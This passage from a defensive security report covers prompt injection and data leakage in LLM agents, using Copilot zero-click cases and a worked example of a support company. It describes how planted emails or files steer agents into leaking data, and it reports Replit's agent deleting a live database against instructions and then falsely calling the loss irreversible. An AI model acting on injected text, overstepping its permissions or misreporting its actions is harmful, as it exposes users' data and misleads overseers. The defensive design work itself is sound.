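*Trust No AI* (2024) describes the earliest of these, which exposed information from the user's inbox. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that Copilot worked with the user's full permissions, so an attacker effectively gained the victim's access without logging in. The attacker could reach emailed security codes, salary information and acquisition plans. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw critical and records no exploitation. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* advises administrators to review what each user can read, which would also reduce the damage from similar flaws in future.

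In ReLeak, the closest repeat of EchoLeak, an unopened email could again influence Copilot's answer to an unrelated question. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed it on December 3 for Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security and with it the team that discovered EchoLeak. Data could leave through images in the answer, links inside files that Copilot created, or programs that Copilot ran in an area meant to have no network access (Faisal, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, 2026). The last fix came between 87 and 109 days after Cato reported the flaws. Cato knows of no real attacks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

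Microsoft had closed the route EchoLeak used to extract data, but the same weakness recurred. Cato's researchers found that Copilot still could not reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions. Each new feature, such as writing files or running code, added another route for data to leak. Cato sells security products, so it has an interest in concluding that "too little progress has been made", but Microsoft's three patches support the finding that these routes were open.

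### Two designs for the invented company

Even if a model can always be deceived, a designer can limit how much its answers could disclose. Suppose the invented company adds a year of tickets, 3.65 million in all, to its document store so that the agent can refer to earlier conversations. The average customer has about 91 of these tickets. For each new ticket, the software makes 12 model calls and adds ten passages to each, so one answer can draw on up to 120 passages.

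| | One index for everyone | Retrieval filtered by customer |
|---|---|---|
| Old tickets within reach | 3.65 million | About 91 |
| Passages from other customers in one answer | Up to 120 | None |
| If the customer deceives the agent | The customer may read other shops' tickets | The customer sees only the shop's own tickets |
| If outside text deceives the agent | Up to 120 shops' information may leak | One shop's information may leak |

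The filter does not make the agent harder to deceive. In the last row, injected text in a supplier's manual could still cause the agent to send the shopkeeper's own tickets to an outsider, as could happen with the employee's files in EchoLeak. Preventing this requires limits on what the agent may send and to whom.

The filter should take the customer number from the login session, because injected text may be able to change a number that the model supplies in its search request. Support staff may read every ticket, so a filter based on their permissions would remove nothing. For them, the software should limit each search to the customer whose ticket is open, so that an answer manipulated by injected text can also draw on only about 91 old tickets.

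### What filtering costs

The effect on speed depends on when the software applies the filter. The simplest method is to search all 3.65 million tickets, take the ten best matches and discard those the customer may not read. But if good matches are spread evenly across 40,000 customers, only about one search in 4,000 would return any of the shopkeeper's own tickets. The software therefore has to select the tickets the customer may read before it searches. That is easy here, because each ticket belongs to one customer and 91 tickets take almost no time to search. It is harder in an office where thousands of people have overlapping rights to the same files.

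Checking permissions afresh for every passage adds some delay. If each check takes 2 milliseconds, running 120 of them one after another adds about a quarter of a second per ticket. At 10,000 tickets a day, the permission system would handle 1.2 million checks, or 14 a second on average. Copying permissions into the index every midnight would avoid this work, but someone who lost access at nine in the morning could keep reading for another 15 hours.

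Permissions also have to be kept up to date. Suppose 1% of the shops change owner each month. If every ticket lists the people who may read it, staff must correct 36,500 tickets a month. If each ticket has only a customer number, and a separate record shows who may act for that customer, they correct 400 records. Somebody still has to decide whether a new owner should see the previous owner's tickets.

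Finally, filtering hides useful answers. Another shop's ticket may explain how to correct the invoice, but the agent can't use it. Staff can write up common solutions, without customers' details, as general articles that everyone can search.

If the company follows fail-safe defaults, the filter also hides documents with missing labels. Customers may not notice that anything is missing, because the model may still write a fluent answer from the remaining passages. The company can record how many passages the filter removes and have staff review unusual counts. Customers should not see these counts, since even the existence of a document can be confidential.

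### Memory that outlasts a conversation

Text can also enter the context without a new search, through long-term memory. Many assistants save notes from one conversation and add them to later ones. If planted text gets into these notes, it can influence answers after the original email or web page is gone. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also warn of contamination between users, in which one person's material enters another's memory.

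In 2026, Microsoft Copilot had a chain of weaknesses, called CoSnitch, that could leak sensitive data. The chain, which Varonis found, relied partly on planting text in Copilot's persistent memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Microsoft fixed it on its servers.

In the invented company, a planted note that never expires could affect all 91 or so tickets a shop sends in a year. If notes expire after 30 days, it could affect seven or eight. If all customers shared one memory, it could affect 300,000 tickets in the same 30 days. The company should therefore keep a separate memory for each customer and record which ticket or document each note came from. It can also refuse to save notes based on retrieved documents, though the agent would then remember less.

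### Caches shared between customers

A cache stores earlier work so that the system can answer faster. One kind stores complete answers and reuses them when a similar question arrives. If the invented company matched answers by the wording of the question alone, a customer who asked "Where is my order?" could receive the delivery details of the first customer who asked it. A second kind stores the model's intermediate calculations for text it has already processed. This kind can reveal information even without returning anyone's words, because an unusually quick response can suggest that someone else recently sent the same text.

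Ordinary software faults can also expose one customer's data to others without any prompt injection. Moia and colleagues cite a fault in ChatGPT's open-source components that leaked active users' names, email addresses and payment details.

The company can share cached answers when the context contained only public documents and no customer's details. It can store every other answer with the customer's number and reuse it only for that customer. If 3,000 of the 10,000 daily tickets contain general questions, such as how long a refund takes, the shared cache still helps with those, but the other 7,000 cost more to answer. Cached answers also have to expire when permissions change, or a former employee of a shop could receive an answer that the live system would withhold.

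### Model servers open to the internet

All these checks run in the application between the customer and the model. The model runs on a server that accepts and returns text, and some popular programs for running open-weight models require no login unless an administrator adds one. If that server is reachable from the internet, a stranger can send it requests directly and bypass the application's checks. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list exposed endpoints, the addresses where programs accept requests, among the weaknesses of deployed systems.

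The stranger's gain depends on what else the server can reach. If the invented company's model server holds no credentials for the document store or the refund tool, the stranger cannot use it to read live accounts or issue refunds. The stranger can still try to extract ticket text that the model memorised in fine-tuning, and can use the company's computers for free. One request a second would add 86,400 model calls a day to the usual 120,000, an increase of 72%.

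The company should put the model server on a private network and have it accept requests only from the application, which must present its own credential. A short program outside the company's network can try to connect every day and alert staff if it succeeds. Staff would then learn within a day if an administrator had opened the server for testing and forgotten to close it.

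## Deciding what an agent is allowed to do

The invented company can keep its refund credentials off the model server, but some program still has to use them when the agent requests a refund. The company must therefore decide which of the agent's requests that program should carry out.

### The May 2026 guidance

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* sorts the risks of agents into five kinds. Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain wrote it. CISA (2026), an American cyber security agency, announced it on May 1, 2026, and the Australian agency, ASD's ACSC, publishes the text.

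| Kind of risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals its identity |
| Design and configuration | Software checks an agent's permissions at start-up and never again |
| Behaviour | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | One agent's error spreads to others that rely on its output |
| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which one caused it |

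To illustrate privilege risk, the agencies describe an organisation that lets an agent handle procurement. The agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and nobody reviews its permissions after the first day. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses. Through the agent, the attacker can change contracts and approve payments, which makes the agent a confused deputy. In the logs, this activity looks like a trusted agent's usual work, so the organisation is slow to notice.

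The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether a simpler process would do. The invented company's agent goes beyond this advice because it reads customers' accounts and pays out money. The company could comply by having the agent draft refunds for staff to issue. But the guidance also sets out controls for high-impact actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to go further. The guidance contains no experiments, so evidence that these controls work has to come from elsewhere.

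### Six steps for setting permissions

The guidance spreads its controls over design, development, deployment and operation. A company setting up an agent can take the main ones in this order:

1. Give each agent its own identity and cryptographic key, and keep a register of approved agents. Services should refuse any agent or key that is not on the register.
2. Give the agent the fewest tools that its task requires, chosen from an approved list of tools and versions.
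3. Issue credentials for one task, and make them expire when the task ends.
4. Check the agent's identity and authority at every call, using one central program that applies the rules.
5. Require a person's approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. The system's designers or operators decide which actions these are, never the agent.
6. Prevent the agent from changing its own permissions. It should not pass them to another agent without an expiry time and a record of who granted them.

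A login shared by two agents, like a password shared by staff, would hide which of them issued a refund.

Giving an agent fewer tools also reduces the risk from vulnerabilities in the tools themselves. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of an open-source agent, cites an audit that found vulnerabilities in about 26% of community-contributed add-on tools.

The agencies use another invented example, similar to the invented company, to argue for checking every call. A support agent looks up account information, and an outside scheduling component receives broad access at start-up. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent still relies on the permissions it checked at start-up, so the attacker reaches sensitive account functions and then the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking every call would add little load or delay at the invented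 company. Its 80,000 tool calls a day average less than one a second, and if each check takes 5 milliseconds, the eight calls on a ticket take 40 milliseconds longer.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, the technology investor Jason Lemkin was building an application on Replit, a service in which an AI agent writes and runs software for its users. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the deletion was irreversible, but he was able to restore the data.

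No attacker was involved. Lemkin's instruction was text in the agent's context, and nothing enforced it except the model's tendency to follow instructions. The agent's task was to write software, and it could have tested that software on a copy of the database, but it also had permission to delete the live one. If its credential had worked only on the copy, the same mistake would have done little harm. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the service would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Replit also promised a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything.

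### What one ticket can reach

Suppose an outsider gains full control of the invented company's agent while it handles one ticket. The damage the outsider can do depends on the agent's credential and on any caps in the refund tool.

| Limits in force | Accounts within reach | Largest loss from refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Standing credential, one refund of up to $50 per account | 40,000 | $2 million |
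| The same, with a cap of 20 refunds an hour | 40,000 | $1,000 an hour |
| Credential tied to the ticket, one refund of up to $50 | 1 | $50 |

The hourly cap gives staff time to react. At $1,000 an hour, an attack that runs from six in the evening until eight the next morning costs $14,000, and reaching the full $2 million would take 83 days. But the cap doesn't protect privacy, because an agent with a standing credential can still read all 40,000 accounts.

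Tying credentials to tickets protects the other accounts, but the company still needs the cap. An outsider can send many tickets, each of which brings a new credential and the chance of another $50 refund. Even together, the two limits wouldn't stop the ten improper refunds a day in the earlier example, because those total $500, far below the cap.

A cap that is too tight delays honest customers. A cap of 20 refunds an hour allows 480 a day, which is plenty if the company normally issues 240. But if one late lorry entitles 60 shops to refunds, the last will wait about three hours. An attacker could also use up the allowance on purpose. Requests above the cap should go to staff instead of failing.

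A small program takes the customer number from the login session and issues the ticket-bound credential, which names that customer, the permitted tools and an expiry time. If each credential lasts ten minutes, about 70 are valid at once on an average day, so a thief who copies all of them from the server could reach about 70 accounts.

The issuing program can create a credential for any customer, so anyone who takes it over can again reach all 40,000 accounts. The company should keep the program on a separate machine and never let it read the text of a ticket.

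### Why filters are not enough

Many companies try to stop prompt injection with a filter that blocks any incoming text that looks like an attack. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", objects that a filter that catches 99% of attacks still fails, because attackers keep trying until they find the other 1%. If each message has an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who sends 100 messages has a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If the filter also wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate tickets, 100 of the invented company's customers need help from staff every day. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) contrasts such filters with defences that do not depend on recognising an attack.

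Tests often make filters look better than this because the attacks in them never change. AgentDojo, the most widely used test, has 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging program Slack, with malicious instructions planted in the material that the agent reads. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version in which the planted text adapts to the defence. The filter PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adaptive attacks succeeded.

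Filters are also weak against attacks hidden in working files. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer by typing commands. On tasks chosen because attacks often succeeded, two general-purpose safety filters reduced the attacks' success rate from about 58% to 44%. Repeatedly reminding the agent to obey only the original request worked better, reducing it to 14%, though some models then completed fewer ordinary tasks.

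A filter is worth having as one layer because it stops the crudest attempts. But the company should not give the agent a permission that is safe only if the filter never misses.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from the text

A designer can instead assume that some hostile text will reach a model, and limit its effects. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, uses two models and keeps outside text away from the one that makes the plan. Willison explains it with the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

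1. A privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. The privileged model never sees the email, so nothing in the email can change the plan.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns one value in a fixed format, in this case an email address.
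4. The interpreter attaches labels to that value, called capabilities, which record where it came from and who may read it. Any value derived from the email carries the same record of its origin.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. If the user already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter asks the user.

In 2023, Willison proposed dividing the work between two such models. That division prevents outside text from determining which tools are used, but a planted sentence could still lead the quarantined model to return an attacker's address. The labels and the final check are meant to catch such an address.

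CaMeL assumes that the user's own request is honest. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a critique from the security company SentinelAI, treats this as a gap. The gap is serious for the invented company because its users are the customers who write the tickets. The company would have to write the plan for each kind of ticket itself and treat the ticket as outside text. For a damaged delivery, the quarantined model could extract the order number from the ticket, while the refund's amount and destination would come from the company's records. A customer could still lie about the damage but could not choose the amount or destination.

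The design also requires somebody to write and maintain a policy for every tool. Tallam and Miller add that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that CaMeL does not inspect the final text it shows to a person. A planted instruction could therefore survive in a summary and mislead the reader. An observer might also learn something confidential from how long a task takes, how many steps it needs or whether it ends in an error.

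### Progent: rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checking program between the agent and its tools without changing the agent itself. The program follows a policy, which is a list of rules that each allow or forbid one tool under certain conditions, such as a maximum amount. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and the program refuses any call that no rule covers. When it refuses a call, it tells the agent why, so that the agent can try another way to finish the task.

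For a ticket from customer 18204, the invented company's policy might look like this:

| Tool | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read account | Allow if the customer number is 18204 |
| Send email | Allow if the recipient is the address on that account |
| Issue refund | Allow if the customer number is 18204 and the amount is at most $50 |
| Any other tool | Refuse |

Writing a policy by hand for every task would take too long, so in Progent a language model drafts one from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. The model may propose changes as the agent gathers more information, but Progent treats these proposals as untrusted because the model may have read planted text by then.

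Instead, Progent compares the old policy with the new one. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A change from policy *P* to *P*′ is a narrowing if *P* already allows every call that *P*′ allows. Progent applies narrowings automatically and treats every other change as an expansion, which needs approval. It compares the two policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver does not read the ticket, so a customer's wording can't influence the comparison. If a ticket leads the drafting model to raise the refund limit from $50 to $500, the solver will classify the change as an expansion.

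Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent does not stop attacks that only alter the agent's written answer, or attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. For example, planted text might lead a shopping agent to choose one seller's product over other valid choices.

### AgentSandbox: a new agent for each task

AgentSandbox, the proposal by Zhang and colleagues mentioned in the first section, uses a persistent agent and temporary ones. The persistent agent keeps the user's long-term profile but never deals with outsiders. For each task, a data minimiser decides which details the task needs and gives them to a new temporary agent. A firewall checks everything that passes between this agent and outside services, including whether each message has the expected format. Another filter checks the temporary agent's result before the persistent agent receives it, and the system then deletes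 the temporary agent.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user planning a trip to Paris. A dishonest hotel service might try to get the traveller's social security number, but the temporary agent does not have it. Any planted instructions disappear with that agent, so they can't affect the next task.

AgentSandbox offers weaker guarantees than CaMeL or Progent. Its firewall follows fixed rules, but its data minimiser follows a policy that the system adjusts by trial and error to balance privacy against task completion. The minimiser may therefore release a detail it should have withheld.

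### Results on AgentDojo

Shi et al. and Zhang et al. both tested agents running GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Zhang et al. also tested four simpler defences, and the table includes the two that blocked the most attacks, a tool filter and an injection detector. The tool filter uses a model to select the necessary tools in advance and removes the rest. The injection detector stops the agent whenever it detects a possible attack.

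| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, before and after | Ordinary tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change |
| AgentSandbox | 44.4% → 4.3% | 83.8% → 82.0% |
| Tool filter | 44.4% → 8.9% | 83.8% → 71.2% |
| Injection detector | 44.4% → 6.8% | 83.8% → 36.6% |

The last three rows average the results for AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. The injection detector blocked most attacks, but with it the agent failed more than half of the tasks it could previously complete. AgentSandbox reduced task completion only slightly on average, but in office work completed tasks fell from 77.5% to 70%. Zhang and colleagues used only one style of attack, which did not adapt.

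Progent reduced successful attacks to 1.0% even though the test automatically approved every policy expansion to imitate a careless user. The initial policy without updates reduced them to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

CaMeL completes fewer ordinary tasks. Tallam and Miller report that it completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, while a revised version of DeepMind's paper gives 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Tallam and Miller attribute many of the failures to CaMeL treating all outside data as equally dangerous. They suggest allowing harmless reading after a basic check and saving the strictest checks for actions such as payments.

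### The comparisons of 2026

In the AutoDojo study, five defences stopped nearly all fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. When the attacks adapted, only Progent, which limits the agent's actions, remained effective. This supports the idea that limiting actions is more robust than recognising hostile text.

Harder tasks reveal the cost. In November 2026, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPI*, turned three demanding tests of agents' ordinary abilities into security tests, again with attacks that adapted. These are some of the results for AppWorld, which simulates everyday consumer apps:

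| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Score on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 50.0% | 82.5% |
| PromptArmor | Filters incoming text | 35.4% | 78.0% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | 25.0% | 80.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits actions with rules that change during the task | 22.9% | 70.5% |
| CaMeL | Separates the plan from outside text | 0.0% | 33.7% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed less than half as much ordinary work as the undefended agent, and it used 2.3 times as many tokens. On a test of command-line work, it stopped every attack but completed no tasks, so its security score there means little. Wang and colleagues also warn that their method had trouble delivering some attacks to CaMeL, which may have inflated its results. They conclude that no defence they tried offered both strong security and strong performance, but they did not test Progent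 or AgentSandbox.

The results are worse still for agents that type commands. Nguyen and colleagues adapted Progent's rules and CaMeL's central idea to such agents, and neither adaptation measurably reduced successful attacks on any of five models. With Progent's rules, the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. Those rules also cut completed work by 64–75% on three of the four models where the team measured it. By contrast, 55–74% fewer attacks succeeded against Llama models trained to resist injection than against the ordinary versions.

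The team tested its own adaptations, so these failures do not refute the original designs, but they do suggest that permissions work best on narrow tools. A refund request contains a customer number and an amount, which a program can easily check. A typed command can do almost anything, and a program can't easily predict its effects from its wording. The invented company should therefore give its agent a refund tool and never a general command line.

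How a company divides work among agents also matters. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examines systems that, like CaMeL, attach security labels to data and track where the data go. Its analysis, which did not run any language models, found that assigning sensitive tools to particular agents can reduce how much useful work these controls block. Using more agents also limits how far labels spread, but the number of connections to watch can grow with the square of the number of agents. Three agents have at most three connections, and ten have at most 45.

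Some designers openly accept that a safer agent will be less versatile. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, whose designs deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". The invented company gives up less than most by using these designs, because its agent only needs to handle support tickets.

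### When nobody knows which permissions a task needs

Critics of least privilege for agents point out that a company often can't list the necessary permissions before the work starts. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests. Until the agent opens the email, nobody knows which tools it will need, and the email may contain an attack.

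Ma and colleagues found that such open-ended requests are also the most dangerous. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the content determine the action than when the user named the action, even if the agent still had to look up details such as an amount. A support agent told simply to resolve each ticket faces this higher risk.

Drafting policies automatically doesn't remove the problem, because the checking program will reliably enforce even a bad rule. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) observes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand.

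Most of the invented company's tickets resemble earlier ones, which gives it an advantage over the maker of a general assistant. It can run the agent on old tickets without letting it act, record which tools it requests, and have staff turn the legitimate requests into rules for each kind of ticket. Staff must read the rules before approving them, since some old tickets may contain the wording that leads to improper refunds. The agencies similarly recommend starting with little access and adding more as operators gain experience.

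Some tickets will not fit any rule. If these make up 3% of the total, staff receive 300 a day. At four minutes each, that is 20 hours of work, or two and a half full-time jobs. The company can reduce the number by adding rules, but each new rule also gives an attacker another one to exploit.

### When people approve without reading

Human approval protects the company only if the person actually evaluates the request. DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that people who receive too many requests may start approving everything. Willison adds that even experts make mistakes, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a fraudulent email while jet-lagged.

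Approval requests can accumulate quickly even when few policy updates need them. Only 6% of Progent's updates on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval, which Shi and colleagues consider a small burden. If each of the invented company's 10,000 daily tickets led to one update, the same rate would produce 600 requests a day. One clerk working eight hours would have 48 seconds for each. Progent's perfect score with human review is little evidence of how attentive a clerk would be at the end of such a day.

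The company can reserve human approval for cases where a person's judgment is useful. Software can approve refunds of up to $50 that match an order and a delivery record, and refuse refunds to customers with no order, so staff see only the doubtful cases. If there are 20 of those a day, a clerk can spend ten minutes on each and finish in under three and a half hours.

The approval screen should take the customer, amount and order from the company's records, not from the agent's summary, because an agent that has followed planted instructions may write a persuasive reason for the refund. The company can also log how long each decision takes (see the next section) and look into a clerk who approves every request within two seconds.

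### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

Checking each call separately can miss harm caused by several calls together. Deng and colleagues describe a user who asked OpenClaw, an agent with wide control over a computer, for a basic security inspection. The agent went on to change the firewall and restart services, and the system became unreachable. Each step seemed reasonable given the one before it. Deng and colleagues add that attackers can deliberately split a harmful task into steps that look harmless.

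In the invented company, the agent may email account details only to the address on the customer's account. This is safe as long as the agent can't change that address. If the company later adds a tool for updating contact details, the agent could use the two tools together to send a customer's information to a stranger, even though each tool works as intended. Whoever approves a new tool therefore has to check it against the existing ones. The company could have the customer confirm any change through the old address, or block the agent from emailing account details for a week after any change.

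Repeated actions can also add up. A shop that sends 91 tickets a year and gets a $50 refund for each collects $4,550 without exceeding the limit for a single ticket. A yearly limit for each customer would prevent this, but the refund tool must then keep a running total instead of checking each request separately.

An attack can sometimes succeed with a single permitted call. Wang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when they altered an action the agent was already going to take, such as by changing the amount of a payment, than when they added a new action. A rule that only lets the agent use the refund tool wouldn't stop this, so the rules also have to cover the amount and the recipient.

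To decide what those rules should allow, Wang and colleagues ask what whoever wrote each piece of text is entitled to decide. A job applicant may describe their qualifications but can't make the hiring decision. Likewise, a customer of the invented company may report that a delivery arrived damaged, but only the company's refund rules can determine what it pays. Such rules can't establish whether the customer's report is true. If an agent believes a false report and pays $50, it is using its permissions as the company intended, and the company can detect the fraud only by comparing that refund with others.

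## Recording what the system does and watching for misuse

To compare one refund with others, the hypothetical company needs a record of how each one came about. An ordinary server log might show only that the agent successfully called the refund tool at 10:42.

### What to record for each request

Saul (2025), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, lists the records that customers of Amazon Web Services often lack when they investigate a security incident. They include prompts and answers, the history of model versions, and the decisions an agent made along the way. Saul, who runs the team that helps these customers, warns that evidence "not collected before the incident" does not exist. Saul recommends linking every log to a question that an investigator might ask. For the invented company, the list could look like this:

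| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| User, taken from the login session | Whose ticket started this? |
| Agent's identity and credential | Which agent acted, and what could it reach? |
| Version of the model and of its standing instructions | Did last week's update cause this? |
| Documents retrieved, with their versions | What had the model read? |
| Tool calls, with their arguments and results | What did the agent request, and what happened? |
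| Permission decisions, including refusals | Which rule allowed or blocked the call? |
| Approvals | Who agreed, what was on the screen, and how long did the decision take? |

ASD's ACSC advises operators to give priority to cases where a safeguard stopped the agent or a human reviewer said no. These refusals are easy to leave out of the record because nothing happened. An agent working normally has little reason to request another customer's account, so if the checking program refuses such a request, the ticket behind it is worth examining even though no data got out.

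The software that carries the calls should write these records, because a model's own account of its actions can be wrong, as Replit's user found. ASD's ACSC recommends using several independent monitoring systems and comparing the agent's reports with the system's logs. Every night, the invented company could compare its records with the bank's list of payments. Any refund that appears in only one of the two needs an explanation.

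The agent should not be able to change the logs either. In an example from the same guidance, a company gives an agent write access to its computers' files so it can install updates. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. The agencies advise running agents where they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it.

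### Traces and the OpenTelemetry conventions

Engineers call each step in a trace a span. A span has a name, a start and end time, its own identifier, and the identifier of the span that started it. An investigator can follow those identifiers back from a payment to the ticket.

Programs from different suppliers can join their spans into one trace only if they use the same names for the same data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* defines common names for spans that cover model calls, spans that cover agents' work, events that hold inputs and outputs, and metrics. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* names the span for each model call after the operation and the model. The span also shows whether the model ran inside the calling program or elsewhere. Greptime (2026), which sells a database for such records, reports that recent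 versions of the conventions added details of tool calls, a span for retrieval and a way to record whole workflows.

The conventions are unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. As of August 21, they still had the status "Development" and no official release. Version 1.37 had already replaced the field "gen_ai.system", which identified the model's supplier, with "gen_ai.provider.name". Programs that used the older conventions continue to do so by default until someone switches them to the newer ones.

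A company with one old program and one new one may therefore store the same fact under two names, and an alert that searches for only one name will miss the records that use the other. The invented company should stay on a fixed version, as it does with other software, and check that its alerts still work after any change.

### The trace of one refund

Suppose customer 18204 reports that a case of jars arrived broken, and the agent refunds $38. The trace might contain the following steps.

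| Step | What the record holds |
|---|---|
| Ticket arrives | Trace identifier, ticket number, customer 18204, time |
| Credential issued | Agent's identity, permitted tools, expiry in ten minutes |
| Retrieval 1 | Identifiers and versions of ten passages, including the refund rules |
| Model call 1 | Hash of the weights, version of the instructions, token counts, request to read the account |
| Permission check 1 | Allowed, because the customer number matches the credential |
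| Tool call 1 | Account read, order and delivery record returned |
| Model calls 2–9, tool calls 2–6 | The same details for each, with their retrievals and checks |
| Model call 10 | Request to refund $38 |
| Permission check 7 | Allowed by rule, because the amount is under $50 and matches a delivery; no human approval needed |
| Tool call 7 | Refund issued, payment number returned |
| Model call 11, permission check 8, tool call 8 | Email sent to the address on the account |
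| Model call 12 | Ticket closed |

With one retrieval before each model call and one check before each tool call, the ticket produces 42 spans. An accountant who questions the payment can start from its number, find the rule that allowed it, and see everything the model received before requesting the refund.

The trace of an improper refund could look almost the same. It would have a valid credential, an allowed amount and a payment number, and the only difference might be a sentence in the ticket. So the company also needs to record the text of at least some tickets.

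### How much text to keep

Spans without the full text take little space. At 1 kilobyte each, 42 spans for each of 10,000 tickets come to 420 megabytes a day. The text is much larger. If the company's model calls average 8,000 tokens, and each token takes about 4 bytes, the daily total is

120,000 × 8,000 × 4 bytes = 3.84 gigabytes

or 1.4 terabytes a year. ASD's ACSC observes that agents' logs are often repetitive, which makes it harder to find anything useful in them, and recommends storage-efficient logging. At the invented company, each of a ticket's 12 model calls includes the standing instructions and much of the earlier conversation again. If three-quarters of the text is repetition, the company can store each passage once, refer to it by its hash, and reduce the total to 0.96 gigabytes a day.

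The text contains customers' private business, which is a better reason for a company of this size to keep less of it than saving space, since even 1.4 terabytes fits on one ordinary disk. Below are three policies, applied to the ten tickets a day whose wording leads to an improper refund. The third assumes that 240 tickets a day end in a refund.

| Full text kept | Size per day | Bad tickets kept |
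|---|---|---|
| Every ticket | 3.84 gigabytes | All ten |
| A random 1% of tickets | 38 megabytes | One every ten days, on average |
| Only tickets that end in a refund | 92 megabytes | All ten |

Random sampling works well for measuring the agent's everyday work but is likely to miss rare attacks. The software should sample whole tickets, because sampling individual calls would leave gaps in every trace.

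Keeping text only for risky actions works well here because all ten bad tickets end in the action the company chose to watch. If an attacker persuaded the agent to reveal something in an email, the company would have the spans but not the text. It could add email to the list of risky actions, but the agent sends an email for almost every ticket, so the company would end up keeping nearly all the text. The software also can't tell at the first model call whether a ticket will end in a refund, so it has to hold the text of each ticket until the agent closes it.

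The company could combine the policies by keeping all text for 30 days, and the spans and text from refund tickets for a year. That takes about 300 gigabytes, compared with 1.55 terabytes for keeping all text and spans for a year. Saul advises checking that records last at least as long as the company usually takes to detect a problem. If staff typically discover a leak after six weeks, 30 days is too short. The law may also set minimum periods, which the next section covers.

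### Why most alerts are false

Nobody can read 10,000 tickets a day, so software has to choose which ones a person sees. Suppose the company has tightened its refund rules and only five bad tickets now arrive each day. A detector flags 90% of bad tickets and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. The share of alerts that are real is

(0.9 × 5) / (0.9 × 5 + 0.01 × 9,995) = 4.5 / 104.45 ≈ 4.3%

The detector rarely misclassifies a ticket, but good tickets outnumber bad ones by about 2,000 to one, so even a small error rate produces about 100 false alarms a day. At five minutes per alert, a clerk spends almost nine hours checking a day's alerts to find four or five bad tickets.

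| Change | Alerts per day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 4% |
| Detector catches every bad ticket | 105 | 5% |
| False alarms fall from 1% to 0.1% | 14 | 31% |
| Detector examines only the 240 refund tickets | 7 | 66% |

Reducing false alarms helps the clerk a great deal, as does looking only where bad tickets are common, but catching more bad tickets barely helps. The last row assumes the detector works as well on refund tickets as on the rest. The company would have to test this, because honest complaints about broken jars probably resemble dishonest ones more than questions about opening hours do.

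The response to an alert should depend on how likely the alert is to be correct. If the company closed a customer's account after every alert, it would punish 22 honest customers for each dishonest one, but it can reasonably hold the payment for an hour while a clerk checks the delivery record. ASD's ACSC similarly recommends that unusual behaviour trigger an alert or a pause, or automatically restrict the agent's permissions. The clerk can start with the alerts where the most money or data is at stake.

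Grouping alerts by customer also helps. A single alert is weak evidence, but two honest tickets from the same shop would both cause false alarms only one time in 10,000 if the detector's errors are independent. The errors may not be independent, since a shopkeeper who writes in an unusual way could set off the detector every time.

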